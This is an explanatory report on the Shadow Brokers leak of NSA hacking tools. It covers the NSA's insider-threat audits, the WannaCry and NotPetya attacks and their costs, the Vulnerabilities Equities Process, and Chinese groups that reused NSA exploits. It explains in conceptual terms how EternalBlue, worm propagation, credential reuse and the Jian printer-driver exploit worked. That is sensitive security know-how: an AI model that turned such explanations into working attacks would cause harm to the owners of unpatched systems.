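Pho and Martin were both still taking documents while the NSA was trying to prevent another Snowden. Snowden had copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the NSA between August 2012 and May 2013. In June 2013 the agency started a programme called Secure the Net, which eventually grew to forty measures, and the NSA's director wanted them all finished by June 2015. Pho did not stop until March 2015, and Martin had material dated 2016.

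Congress asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to check whether the measures worked. The auditors visited four NSA sites and finished their report on 29 August 2016, two days after Martin's arrest. The public saw a redacted version only in June 2017, after a freedom of information request, according to Government Executive (2017).

They examined seven measures for controlling the people who could do the most damage. Privileged users, such as system administrators, have more access than ordinary staff because they maintain and configure the computers. Data transfer agents may move files on or off a system with removable media, such as thumb drives. An air-gapped network needs such people because files still have to be moved in and out, but each is a possible route for theft.

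| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Create a tiered model for system administration | Done |
| Count the system administrators | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; server racks were unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Require two-stage authentication for system administration | Partly done; some high-risk users were not covered |
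| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effectively done |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not done; the number rose |

The NSA had told the auditors that it had completed both reductions. But it did not know how many privileged users it had before Snowden, because it had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet that it no longer had by the time of the audit. After the leak, it withdrew privileged access from only some users, chosen arbitrarily, and made them reapply with a justification. The auditors wrote that the NSA should have made its reduction from the resulting baseline, but it reported the baseline itself as the reduction. The number of privileged users then climbed steadily.

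The NSA's list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's leak, so officials could only guess at the total. In January 2014 the agency made everyone who wanted to be an agent apply. The number of applications was lower than the guess, and in March the NSA declared the reduction complete. It then approved more and more agents over the following year. The published report leaves out the numbers, so readers cannot tell how large the increase was. The auditors blamed the lack of an overall strategy. The NSA had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing particular risks, and it did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016.

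The NSA agreed with the recommendations but defended its record, telling the auditors that it had acted under great urgency and that nobody could eliminate the insider threat. The auditors accepted the second point. The new application process had some value, because the agency could now list the people it had authorised, which it could not do in 2013. Having more data transfer agents is not necessarily a failure if the work requires them and someone monitors what they do, but the NSA had not fully introduced that monitoring.

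A follow-up audit in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017) came out that December with most of its text removed. The auditors recommended that the NSA find every desktop computer on its network and work out how to monitor those without user activity monitoring. They also called for immediate action to secure one internal network, whose name the public version omits. Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, accepted that the agency had lacked a prioritised strategy, had not fully carried out its plans, had too few internal controls and had not set up adequate physical inspections.

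His last admission may be the most relevant to Martin and Pho, since both took home paper documents, and software cannot stop someone from carrying those out. The auditors found that the NSA had carried out fewer inspections at its entrances and exits after starting its newer security programme. Neither the prosecutors' detention filing against Martin nor the Justice Department's statements on the two men explain how the digital files left, so nobody can link either theft to a particular failing that the auditors found.

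Until August 2016, the NSA's chief information officer directly managed only the office computers and some large mission systems. Other directorates ran their own specialised networks, so a new rule could take effect in one part of the NSA well before another. The agency told the auditors that this arrangement had made it harder to secure everything to the same standard, and that it had since put all its networks under one directorate.

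### Where the files could have come from

Prosecutors have not publicly charged anyone with the leak. ThreatCluster's *Unsolved Mystery of the Shadow Brokers* (2026), an automated summary of press articles from May 2026, reported that no one had been arrested and that the Shadow Brokers were still unidentified. Several explanations fit part of the evidence.

Martin cannot have posted the messages himself, because the Shadow Brokers published again on 28 August 2016, the day after his arrest, and continued for more than a year while he was in jail. Emptywheel considered it possible that someone had copied files from his computers without his knowledge. He had remote storage accounts and had once had access to what looked like the same material. But after almost three years of investigation, officials had not shown that his files had reached anyone.

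Pho's dates fit better. He was taking files home when the newest file in the group's first archive was written, in October 2013, and his computer was exposed to outsiders a year later. Ars Technica wrote that his tools were probably among those the Shadow Brokers published, and emptywheel also called him a likely source. But Pho was a developer and would have had little use for some of what the group released. The old list of staging servers and the notes on the intrusion into EastNets, a banking service bureau, look like the working files of people who carried out operations. Pho could have collected them anyway, as Martin collected the plan he had no need to see, but nobody has published evidence that he did.

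Reuters reported another theory on 23 September 2016, which De Tomas Colatin also lists. Investigators were looking into whether an NSA employee or contractor had left the tools on a remote computer during an operation about three years earlier, where Russian hackers found them. According to Reuters, the person had admitted the mistake soon afterwards. The NSA had then watched for signs that anyone else was using the tools, and had not warned the companies whose products were at risk because it saw none. This would explain why the first archive contained tools for attacking firewalls, and why its newest file was three years old. It would also mean the NSA had chosen not to tell Cisco about a flaw that a rival might already have known about.

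But the investigators were working with what the Shadow Brokers had published by September 2016. The later releases included the Windows tools, the banking files and server records going back to 2000. It is hard to see why an operator would have put all of that on one outside machine. The mistake could still explain the first archive if the group had more than one source.

The same objection applies to the idea that a foreign service broke into a staging server, which would normally hold only the tools for a few operations. An intruder inside the NSA's network could have reached everything, but breaking in would have been much harder, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. A home computer holding a collection like Pho's or Martin's would have been an easier target, with nearly as much to steal.

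An insider could also have leaked the files deliberately. A former NSA employee argued in the press that the files could only have come from inside the agency, according to ThreatCluster. Snowden was almost certainly not that insider, because he finished copying his documents in May 2013, five months before the date on the newest file in the first archive. Someone still at the NSA in 2016 would presumably have had newer tools to offer, so the dates better fit someone who left around the end of 2013, or who made one copy then and kept it. File dates are easy to change, though, and the group may have held back newer material.

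The breadth of the releases suggests that they came from a large internal collection, and an insider is the most likely person to have copied one. It is unknown whether that person published the files or lost them to someone else, and records of who could have copied them are poor. If the copying took place in late 2013, the NSA had not yet rebuilt its list of people allowed to move data on removable media, so investigators would have had no reliable way to identify those people.

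## WannaCry and NotPetya: what the leaked exploits did

Auditors, economists and prosecutors have traced much of the damage that followed the Shadow Brokers' leaks of NSA files, though nobody has publicly explained how the group obtained them. Within eleven weeks of the April 2017 release, two groups of attackers had built EternalBlue, the NSA's exploit for Windows file sharing, into malware that spread on its own between machines. WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England in May, and NotPetya halted container terminals, vaccine production and parcel deliveries in June.

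Microsoft had patched the flaw a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit:

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft issues the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 |

Much of the argument over the NSA's responsibility turns on this head start.

### How EternalBlue worked

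A Windows computer that shares files has to accept requests from other machines at any time, so the part of Windows that handles SMB, the file-sharing protocol, runs constantly in the background. EternalBlue attacked version 1 of SMB, which was decades old but still included in Windows so that older equipment could connect. Certain malformed requests caused a buffer overflow, the same type of flaw as in Cisco's firewalls, and let the sender run code on the computer.

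The attacker did not need a password, and the code ran in the kernel, which gave the attacker full control of the machine. Most malware depends on somebody opening an attachment or clicking on a link, which slows its spread. A worm that carries EternalBlue can find other machines that answer SMB requests, attack them and copy itself across without any user action. Each new copy does the same until no vulnerable machine is within reach.

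Many organisations block SMB requests from the internet but allow them inside their own networks so that staff can share files. One infected computer behind the firewall could therefore reach all its neighbours. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, noted in its *Investigation* (2017) that organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst affected by WannaCry.

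NSA operators had used EternalBlue against one chosen target at a time, and the agency had not built it to spread like this. In the early years, operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each attack because the exploit often crashed the target's computer. They nicknamed it "EternalBlueScreen", after the blue screen that Windows shows when it crashes. The NSA later made it more stable.

### The NSA's warning to Microsoft

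Former NSA employees quoted in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post article from May 2017, said the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years. One described the intelligence it produced as "unreal", and another compared using it to fishing with dynamite. They said officials had understood the danger and some had discussed telling Microsoft. One said the entire Department of Defense would have been vulnerable if a target had noticed the exploit and turned it on the United States.

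The former employees spoke anonymously and the NSA did not comment, so outsiders cannot verify the five-year figure. But the account does not flatter the agency, and the sources had little obvious reason to invent such a long period of use.

The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, according to the same article. A former senior Obama administration official said the Shadow Brokers' first release, in August 2016, had set off a debate in the government. By then the exploits had lost much of their intelligence value, so officials decided the NSA would alert the affected companies. The article does not date the warning to Microsoft. The patch came seven months after the first release and about two months after the group advertised Windows tools for sale.

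The August archive contained tools for attacking firewalls, but Harold Martin's arrest may explain how the NSA knew that a Windows exploit was also at risk. Former officials told the Post that the Shadow Brokers' tools were identical to ones Martin had taken, and that he had allegedly taken almost the entire library. If so, the search of his house could have shown the NSA which tools might leak next, even if nobody had copied the files from him.

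Critics also thought the NSA had warned too few people. Goodin, in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, wrote that officials had failed to convey publicly how severe the flaw was. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, said that the disclosure had worked but that no senior official had publicly said the patch was urgent. A public warning before 14 April could have led attackers to study the patch and work out the flaw. That reason for silence ended when the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and owners still had four weeks to patch before WannaCry.

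### WannaCry

WannaCry began to spread on Friday 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom in bitcoin for the key. The National Audit Office counted more than 200,000 infected computers in at least 100 countries. SC Magazine reported more than 300,000 computers, and Fortune (2017) reported at least 150 countries. Victims included hospitals in Britain, the Russian Interior Ministry and tax offices in Brazil, but the United States mostly escaped.

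Before encrypting anything, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address. If it got an answer, it shut itself down. WannaCry's developers may have intended this check to detect researchers' test environments, some of which answer every request. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it that evening. The address then acted as a kill switch that stopped new copies from locking computers, but it could not recover files already encrypted.

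WannaCry locked 34 hospital trusts in England out of their devices, and 29 of them were in the North or in the Midlands and East. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, thought these regions had suffered more because the malware reached them earlier in the day, not because their security was worse.

In December 2017 the American and British governments publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry, which North Korea denied. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, in 2018. They relied on email and social media accounts, and on code shared with earlier attacks such as the one on Sony Pictures in 2014. If they are right, North Korea tried to extort money from hospitals using an exploit that another state had written for spying.

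#### The National Health Service

The National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. It had first put the figure at 81, according to Tripwire.

| Effect on the NHS in England | Number |
|---|---|
| Trusts locked out of devices | 34 |
| Trusts not infected but disrupted | 46 |
| GP practices infected | 595 |
| Pieces of diagnostic equipment infected | 1,220 (1% of the total) |
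| Trusts that diverted emergency patients | 5 |
| Appointments identified as cancelled | 6,912 |
| Appointments cancelled, estimated total | 19,494 |
| Urgent cancer referrals cancelled | at least 139 |

Precautions and broken connections disrupted more NHS trusts than the malware did. Some trusts switched off their email and other systems because they had not received timely advice from central NHS bodies, and staff went back to pen and paper. Others could not get test results because they shared systems with an infected trust.

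The estimate of 19,494 cancelled appointments is much less certain than the count of 6,912. NHS England had not collected data on follow-up outpatient appointments, so it scaled up the count using the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments. Nobody collected figures for cancelled GP appointments or diverted ambulances. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, but they relied on the usual reporting channels, which could easily miss harm such as a cancer diagnosed a few weeks late.

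The Department of Health told the auditors that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom and that it did not know what the disruption had cost. In 2018 it estimated the cost at £92 million, of which about £19 million was for care lost during the attack and nearly all the rest was for IT work afterwards. In the week of the attack, the risk-modelling company Cyence estimated worldwide losses at up to $4 billion, before actual losses could be counted.

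Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install it. But it could not order them to act, and the department had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected the cybersecurity of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

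Old software was a smaller problem than early press coverage implied. About 5 percent of the NHS's equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft published a patch only after the attack began. Some of these XP systems were inside MRI scanners, which trusts could not update themselves and suppliers often supported poorly. Trusts could have isolated the scanners from the rest of the network, but staff would then have had to carry results by hand. NHS Digital told the auditors that better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected any organisation, patched or not.

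### NotPetya

NotPetya entered most of its victims' networks through M.E.Doc, accounting software that many firms in Ukraine used to file taxes. Hackers broke into the supplier, planted a back door in the program and used it to deliver the malware on 27 June 2017. NotPetya could spread from a small office in Ukraine through a multinational company's whole network, even if the company had made no mistake in choosing the software.

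NotPetya looked like Petya, ransomware from 2016, and displayed a ransom demand. But its creators kept no record of the decryption keys, so paying achieved nothing. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes it as an attack by Russian military intelligence, the GRU, that was meant to cripple Ukrainian infrastructure but spread beyond its target. Aviatrix, a network security company, attributes it to the GRU's Unit 74455, also known as Sandworm. The American and British governments blamed Russia in February 2018, and American prosecutors charged six GRU officers in 2020. Russia denied involvement.

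NotPetya could spread within a network using two of the leaked exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance. It also used a version of Mimikatz, a tool already common among hackers, which reads login details from the memory of a Windows machine. If an administrator had recently logged on to the infected computer, the malware could use that administrator's password to log on to other computers and run itself there. Patches did not prevent this, because the login was valid. As Crosignani and colleagues explain, NotPetya could infect an unpatched machine with an exploit, collect passwords there and use them to spread to patched ones.

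#### What it cost

Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 news articles for listed firms outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit directly. They found eight with usable data:

| Company | Business | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Pharmaceuticals | $670 million |
| FedEx | Parcel delivery | $400 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $180 million |
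| Reckitt Benckiser | Consumer goods | $117 million |
| Nuance | Speech and transcription software | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million |
| WPP | Advertising | $15 million |

The listed losses total about $1.8 billion. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days while handling most of its business by hand. FedEx's European subsidiary was still doing some of its work manually six weeks later. The figures are the companies' own estimates, and they do not all count the same things. Merck's figure covers lost sales as well as repairs, but the company later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers for the same attack. The list also omits all victims in Ukraine, where NotPetya did most of its damage, and victims such as hospitals and government agencies.

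The study mainly aimed to measure losses among uninfected firms that depended on an infected one. The economists used a database of supply relationships to identify 233 customers of the eight companies, then compared each customer's profits before and after the attack with those of similarly sized firms in the same country and industry. A medical equipment maker that shipped its goods with Maersk, for example, might be compared with one that used another shipping line. This removes the effect of any shock that hit both equally, such as a weak year for medical equipment.

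The customers' operating profits fell by 1.3 percentage points of their total assets relative to similar firms, or about a quarter of the typical firm's profits. Crosignani and colleagues conservatively put the customers' losses at $7.3 billion, about four times what the eight companies themselves had lost. Customers with at least five suppliers in the same industry as the infected one showed no fall in profits, as one would expect if missing deliveries were the cause. The affected customers drew on cash and bank credit and kept up investment and employment. The economists found no significant losses among the eight companies' suppliers or the customers' own customers.

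The $7.3 billion estimate is imprecise. Given the study's margin of error, the true fall in profits could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. If the dollar total changes in proportion, it could be less than $1 billion or almost $14 billion. Some of the comparison firms may also have won business from the affected ones, which would make the difference between them larger than the loss to the economy. On the other hand, any affected customers missing from the database would have been counted in the comparison group, lowering the estimate. When Crosignani and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023, they still reported a fourfold amplification.

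Aviatrix and many others give a larger total, more than $10 billion worldwide. The figure comes from a White House assessment that Thomas Bossert, Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg. The White House never published a calculation. The economists' two figures add up to $9.1 billion, but they don't confirm the White House total because they exclude Ukraine, which the White House presumably included.

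### How much of the damage the leak caused

WannaCry's earlier versions allow a rough test of how much EternalBlue added. The security company Symantec found versions from February, March and April 2017 that were almost identical to the one released in May, except that they spread with stolen passwords. They infected only a few organisations. The version with EternalBlue infected more than 200,000 computers in days. The attackers may have aimed the earlier versions at selected targets, but the difference is too large for that to explain most of it.

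Owners who had installed Microsoft's patch were safe from WannaCry, which complicates the argument that the leak was to blame. But the patch was itself a result of the theft. If nobody had stolen EternalBlue, the NSA would probably have kept using it and Microsoft would probably not have fixed the flaw in March. The North Korean hackers would then have had neither the exploit nor a patch they could study to work out the flaw, though they might have found it themselves.

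The Shadow Brokers' decision to publish probably accounts for most of WannaCry's reach, while slow patching by owners determined who suffered from it. If the Shadow Brokers had published nothing after the theft, and the NSA had still warned Microsoft, skilled programmers could have compared Windows before and after the patch, found the flaw and written an exploit, but this would have taken time. The Shadow Brokers gave everyone a finished exploit that even a novice could use, and WannaCry followed 28 days later.

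The leak contributed less to NotPetya than to WannaCry. The GRU got in through M.E.Doc, which was unrelated to the leak, and the malware would have spread through many networks with stolen passwords alone. By 27 June the patch had been available for 105 days and owners had seen what WannaCry did, so fewer vulnerable machines should have been left. The exploits mattered where NotPetya landed on a computer with no useful passwords in its memory, because it could then break into a single unpatched computer on the same network and steal passwords there.

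Crosignani and colleagues say that NotPetya's easy spread depended on EternalBlue, but their evidence is about profits, not how each network was infected. They also describe EternalBlue as a tool for harvesting passwords, which is what Mimikatz does. No published study breaks down the infected machines by how NotPetya reached them. The $10 billion is therefore an upper limit on the damage the leak caused through NotPetya, and the true share could be far lower.

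### EternalBlue since 2017

Criminals were using EternalBlue before WannaCry. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers had been using it since at least 2 May 2017 to spread Adylkuzz, a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Adylkuzz attracted little attention because it did not lock files. It also blocked further SMB attacks on the machines it infected, to keep out competitors, which may have protected some of them from WannaCry.

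WannaCry itself kept circulating. In August 2018 a variant stopped production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, after staff installed software on a new machine without catching the infection. In February 2022, nearly five years after the patch, the US government added the flaw behind EternalBlue to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. It had started the list only in November 2021, so the date is weak evidence of when attacks took place. In 2024 the security company NetbyteSEC was still describing attacks in which LemonDuck, another cryptocurrency miner, broke into machines through the same flaw.

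EternalBlue's role is doubtful in at least one reported case. Ransomware paralysed much of Baltimore's city government in May 2019, and the New York Times reported that EternalBlue had been a key part of the attack. Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland congressman, then said that the NSA had told him there was no evidence of this. Attackers have many other ways into old Windows networks, so it is risky to blame EternalBlue for every infection.

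It is unclear how often attackers still use it in 2026. The latest data from Google's threat intelligence group, reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), cover recently disclosed flaws, but they suggest that users now have less time to install a patch than they did in 2017. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute most of the increase to flaws that were already public, and think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into working exploits faster. One attacker had a working exploit within four days of disclosure. If an agency warned a software maker about a stolen exploit today, the owners of unpatched machines would be in more danger than they were in the spring of 2017, even if the thieves published nothing.

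### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

For years the NSA used an internal procedure to decide whether to report a software flaw to its maker or keep it secret. In the spring of 2014, the National Security Council, which advises the president, began a process that included other agencies, among them the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. By then the NSA had been using EternalBlue for about two years, possibly longer. It is not publicly known whether the new process reviewed the flaw it exploited before the theft. According to Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017), the agency engaged with the process only when it could no longer prevent the exploit's release.

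The White House published the rules on 15 November 2017, five months after NotPetya. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, links the publication to criticism that attackers had exploited flaws the government had withheld, and to general demands for openness. In the accompanying statement, reproduced by Sauter (2017) in *Document*, the White House cited how much of what Americans value had become digital.

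Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter, an agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known reports it to a secretariat. Other agencies with an interest argue for telling the maker or keeping the flaw secret, and a board of their representatives decides. An agency that disagrees can take the matter to the National Security Council. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it has to reconsider every year. The stated presumption is disclosure, unless the government can show an "overriding interest" in using the flaw.

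The board considers how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to learn of the flaw and how valuable it is for intelligence. The likelihood that others will learn of it can include theft, but the charter has no separate test of how well the agency that wants to keep the flaw protects its exploits. After the Shadow Brokers, that is a serious omission, because a flaw is much more dangerous when the agency keeping it repeatedly loses its files.

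Two other features favour secrecy. The NSA runs the secretariat, although it probably has the most to gain of any agency from keeping flaws secret. And some flaws never reach the board, for example because an agreement with a foreign partner or a seller forbids disclosure. This could matter more as agencies buy more of their exploits from private companies.

#### The case for keeping flaws

Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, told the Post that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who introduced the charter, argued that the United States needs some flaws to use against very capable adversaries whose activities it might otherwise miss, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017). The former employees' description of what EternalBlue had collected supports this. Samir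 Jain, a former White House official, pointed out that the most widespread flaws are often both the most valuable and the most dangerous because they open the largest number of targets.

Defenders of the NSA add that it discloses most of the flaws it finds. Keith Alexander, its director until 2014, put the share at about 90 percent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the other 10 percent were. An agency that reported nine minor flaws and kept one like EternalBlue would also have disclosed 90 percent.

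#### The case against

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling software flaws that they could not protect. He compared the loss of EternalBlue to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". A stolen exploit is harder to notice than a stolen missile, but it is also easier to defend against, because the flaw it uses can be patched.

According to an article in The Conversation, if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, users would have had years instead of two months to install the patch, and many more would have done so. New computers would also have come with the fix. Microsoft still supported Windows XP in 2012, so hospitals could probably have gotten a patch for their scanners through the suppliers before support ended in 2014. The NSA would have lost five years of intelligence, whose value nobody outside the government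 can assess.

Ledgett's and Smith's arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Ledgett assumes that the NSA can keep its retained flaws secret and Smith assumes that it can't. Alexander himself said that the government had to do better at protecting its tools. Secrecy also mostly benefits the agency that uses the flaw, while a leak mostly harms people who had no say in the decision to keep the flaw secret, including English patients and foreign shipping companies.

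#### What the public can see of the process

Congress requires an annual report on the process, but most of it is classified. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the intelligence committees receive the number of flaws that agencies submitted and the number they excluded from review. The public gets a short appendix. Senator Ron Wyden published the first one as the Biden administration was ending.

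According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of these were reconsiderations of flaws from earlier years, so the reviews do sometimes change the outcome. The appendix omits the number of flaws the government kept, so nobody can test Alexander's 90 percent figure. The intelligence agencies also do not collect data on how many of the 39 the makers patched. That gap is strange after WannaCry, when a patch had existed for two months but many owners had not installed it.

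The number of known flaws is now growing much faster than in 2017. Monthly disclosures worldwide rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google's data. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI probably found could let an attacker run code remotely on a target, as EternalBlue did, compared with 26 percent of the others. *After the Flood* (2026), by cyber policy researcher Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, argues that this calls for changes to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Daniel was the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the 2014 version of the process began.

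The US government already has a separate channel for flaws that AI finds. Gold Eagle, which the White House created in 2026, takes reports from AI developers and other companies that choose to take part, checks the reports and passes them to the software makers, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It aims to get flaws fixed, so a flaw reported there should not stay secret for long. But the Department of War, which includes the NSA, is one of the three bodies that manage it. Companies considering joining have reason to ask who can see a report before the patch is ready, and whether any of those people also look for flaws to exploit.

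## NSA tools in Chinese hands before the leak

American officials deciding whether to keep a software flaw secret are supposed to estimate how likely others are to learn of it. In at least two cases, hackers linked to China had obtained some of the NSA's own code and were exploiting a flaw from its collection before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec described one case in May 2019, and the Israeli security company Check Point described the other in February 2021.

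### Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar

Buckeye, which other researchers call APT3 or Gothic Panda, had been spying since at least 2009, mainly on organisations in the United States. CERT-EU (2019), the security team for European Union institutions, calls the group Chinese, and SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* adds that researchers have linked it to China's Ministry of State Security. Symantec's *Buckeye* does not link the group to a country. American prosecutors charged three alleged members in November 2017.

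On 31 March 2016, four and a half months before the Shadow Brokers' first post, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a program that Symantec calls Bemstour. An hour later it used Bemstour against an educational institution in Belgium. Bemstour broke into Windows computers and installed a variant of DoublePulsar, the NSA implant that runs in the Windows kernel. The attackers used DoublePulsar to load another program, which let them keep their access even after they removed the implant. Symantec thought they were probably seeking information.

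An exploit like Bemstour corrupts the target's memory, and it needs to know how that memory is laid out to avoid crashing the machine. Bemstour corrupted memory through the same SMB flaw as two NSA exploits, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy. Each of the three used a different flaw to learn the layout, and Bemstour's was a zero-day that Buckeye had apparently found itself. Microsoft fixed the shared flaw in March 2017, almost a year after the attack in Hong Kong, and Buckeye's in March 2019, six months after Symantec reported it.

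Buckeye used a different version of DoublePulsar from the one the Shadow Brokers later published. Buckeye's version included code for Windows 8.1 and Windows Server 2012 R2, so it was probably newer. It also had an extra layer of obfuscation, which makes code harder to recognise, and Symantec thought DoublePulsar's original developers might have added this layer. If they did, Buckeye and the Shadow Brokers had copies from different dates and probably got them in different ways.

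Symantec did not know how Buckeye had obtained the tools, but thought the best-supported explanation was that Buckeye had recorded the network traffic of an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from it. An exploit that works over a network has to send its data to the target, so anyone recording the traffic there captures that data. FuzzBunch, the program NSA operators used to launch such attacks, would not appear in that traffic, and Buckeye never used it. Buckeye also used DoublePulsar only against 32-bit computers. When it extended Bemstour to 64-bit machines in September 2016, it wrote its own replacement for DoublePulsar, as one might expect of a group that had captured only the 32-bit version.

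The evidence is circumstantial. Buckeye may have had FuzzBunch but preferred its own software. Symantec also considered a poorly secured NSA server and a rogue insider as possible sources, but thought the technical evidence supported these explanations less well. Its press statement, *Buckeye attack group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers leak*, was more confident and described a group "recovering otherwise unknown exploits and tools used against them". The analysis supports only the more cautious wording.

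Buckeye's known tools disappeared in mid-2017, but somebody kept using Bemstour and the DoublePulsar variant until at least September 2018. The targets in 2017 were in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. Buckeye may have continued working with new tools or passed Bemstour to another group. The latest copy that Symantec found dated from 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second flaw, so its developers were still working on it.

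### Jian, a copy of an NSA exploit

The evidence in the second case is stronger because the researchers could compare the two exploits line by line. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) examines Jian, an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to APT31, a Chinese group also called Zirconium. An intruder who already has limited rights on a Windows computer uses Jian to gain full control of it. Jian exploits a flaw in how the kernel handled printer drivers. The kernel trusted data that an ordinary program could supply, which let an attacker make the kernel run their own code.

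The security team at the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin found Jian in use and reported it to Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. Itkin and Cohen took this as a hint that APT31 had attacked an American target, but nobody has named the victim.

Jian contained an unusual table of settings for different versions of Windows. A search for other programs with the same table found two files from the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release. Both belonged to DanderSpritz, the NSA's software for working inside a computer after breaking in. One of them, an exploit called EpMe, attacked the same flaw as Jian.

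Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen looked for similarities that the flaw could not explain. Both exploits build a set of fake graphics objects in the same positions in memory, although other positions would work. Both record details of the Windows version in the same order, including a field that neither uses. They also share arbitrary values, such as a window named "h" and a print job numbered 5. Both give the printer driver a name consisting of two East Asian characters that make no sense together in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Changing these values did not affect whether the exploit worked. Itkin and Cohen thought it very unlikely that both teams had borrowed from an unknown common source, and found no trace of one.

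They then had to work out who had copied whom, and several oddities in Jian pointed to APT31 as the copier:

- Jian has code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA's developers had a reason to include it, because EpMe shared a module with another exploit, EpMo, that did work on Windows 2000.
- Someone had partly renumbered the Windows service packs, so that zero meant both "invalid" and a real version. A developer writing from scratch would have had no reason to do this, but one afraid of breaking somebody else's code might.
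- A message left in the code for debugging refers to an "overflow", which is a different type of flaw. It may be a language error, or the developer may not have understood how the exploit worked.
- Every Equation Group exploit of this type that the researchers had examined, going back to 2008, named its window "h" when it needed one.

The dates are also consistent with APT31 having copied the exploit from the NSA. The DanderSpritz files date from 2013, the exploit inside Jian from 27 October 2014 and the complete program from 6 May 2015. A developer can forge such dates, but the oddities in the code would still be evidence of copying. Lockheed Martin caught Jian before the Shadow Brokers published EpMe, so APT31 cannot have copied EpMe from the public release.

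The comparison also showed that Microsoft did not fix the flaw behind EpMo until 9 May 2017, 25 days after the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Itkin and Cohen could find no public identifier for the fix. EpMo worked on versions of Windows that Microsoft still supported, so even a fully updated machine could be vulnerable to the leaked NSA exploit during that time. EpMo was much less dangerous than EternalBlue, however, because an attacker needed to have access to the computer already.

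### Capture, theft or coincidence

How APT31 got the files is less clear. Itkin and Cohen thought it might have captured EpMe during an NSA operation against a Chinese target, or on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching. They also considered that APT31 might have attacked the NSA's own infrastructure.

APT31 could plausibly have captured EpMe during an NSA operation, because it has to run on the victim's machine, where the owner or another intruder can keep a copy. But Itkin and Cohen found that APT31 had both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions, and an operator needs only the one that fits the machine. APT31 would have had to capture EpMe on two kinds of computer or find a toolkit that included both versions. Such a toolkit could have been on a staging server or on an NSA worker's home computer, also a suspected source of the Shadow Brokers' files.

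Anyone who had stolen all of DanderSpritz would also have had EpMo, and Itkin and Cohen saw no sign that APT31 had it. The group may have kept other stolen exploits hidden, but a copy of a single exploit looks more like a capture than a large theft. Later that year, Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group's Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021) left the question open, saying only that Jian's developers had got early access "some other way".

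Independent discovery cannot explain Jian, because it shares arbitrary values with EpMe. It could partly explain Buckeye's case, since a group able to find one SMB flaw could have found another. But Buckeye must still have obtained the NSA's implant from somewhere, since two teams would not independently write the same program.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

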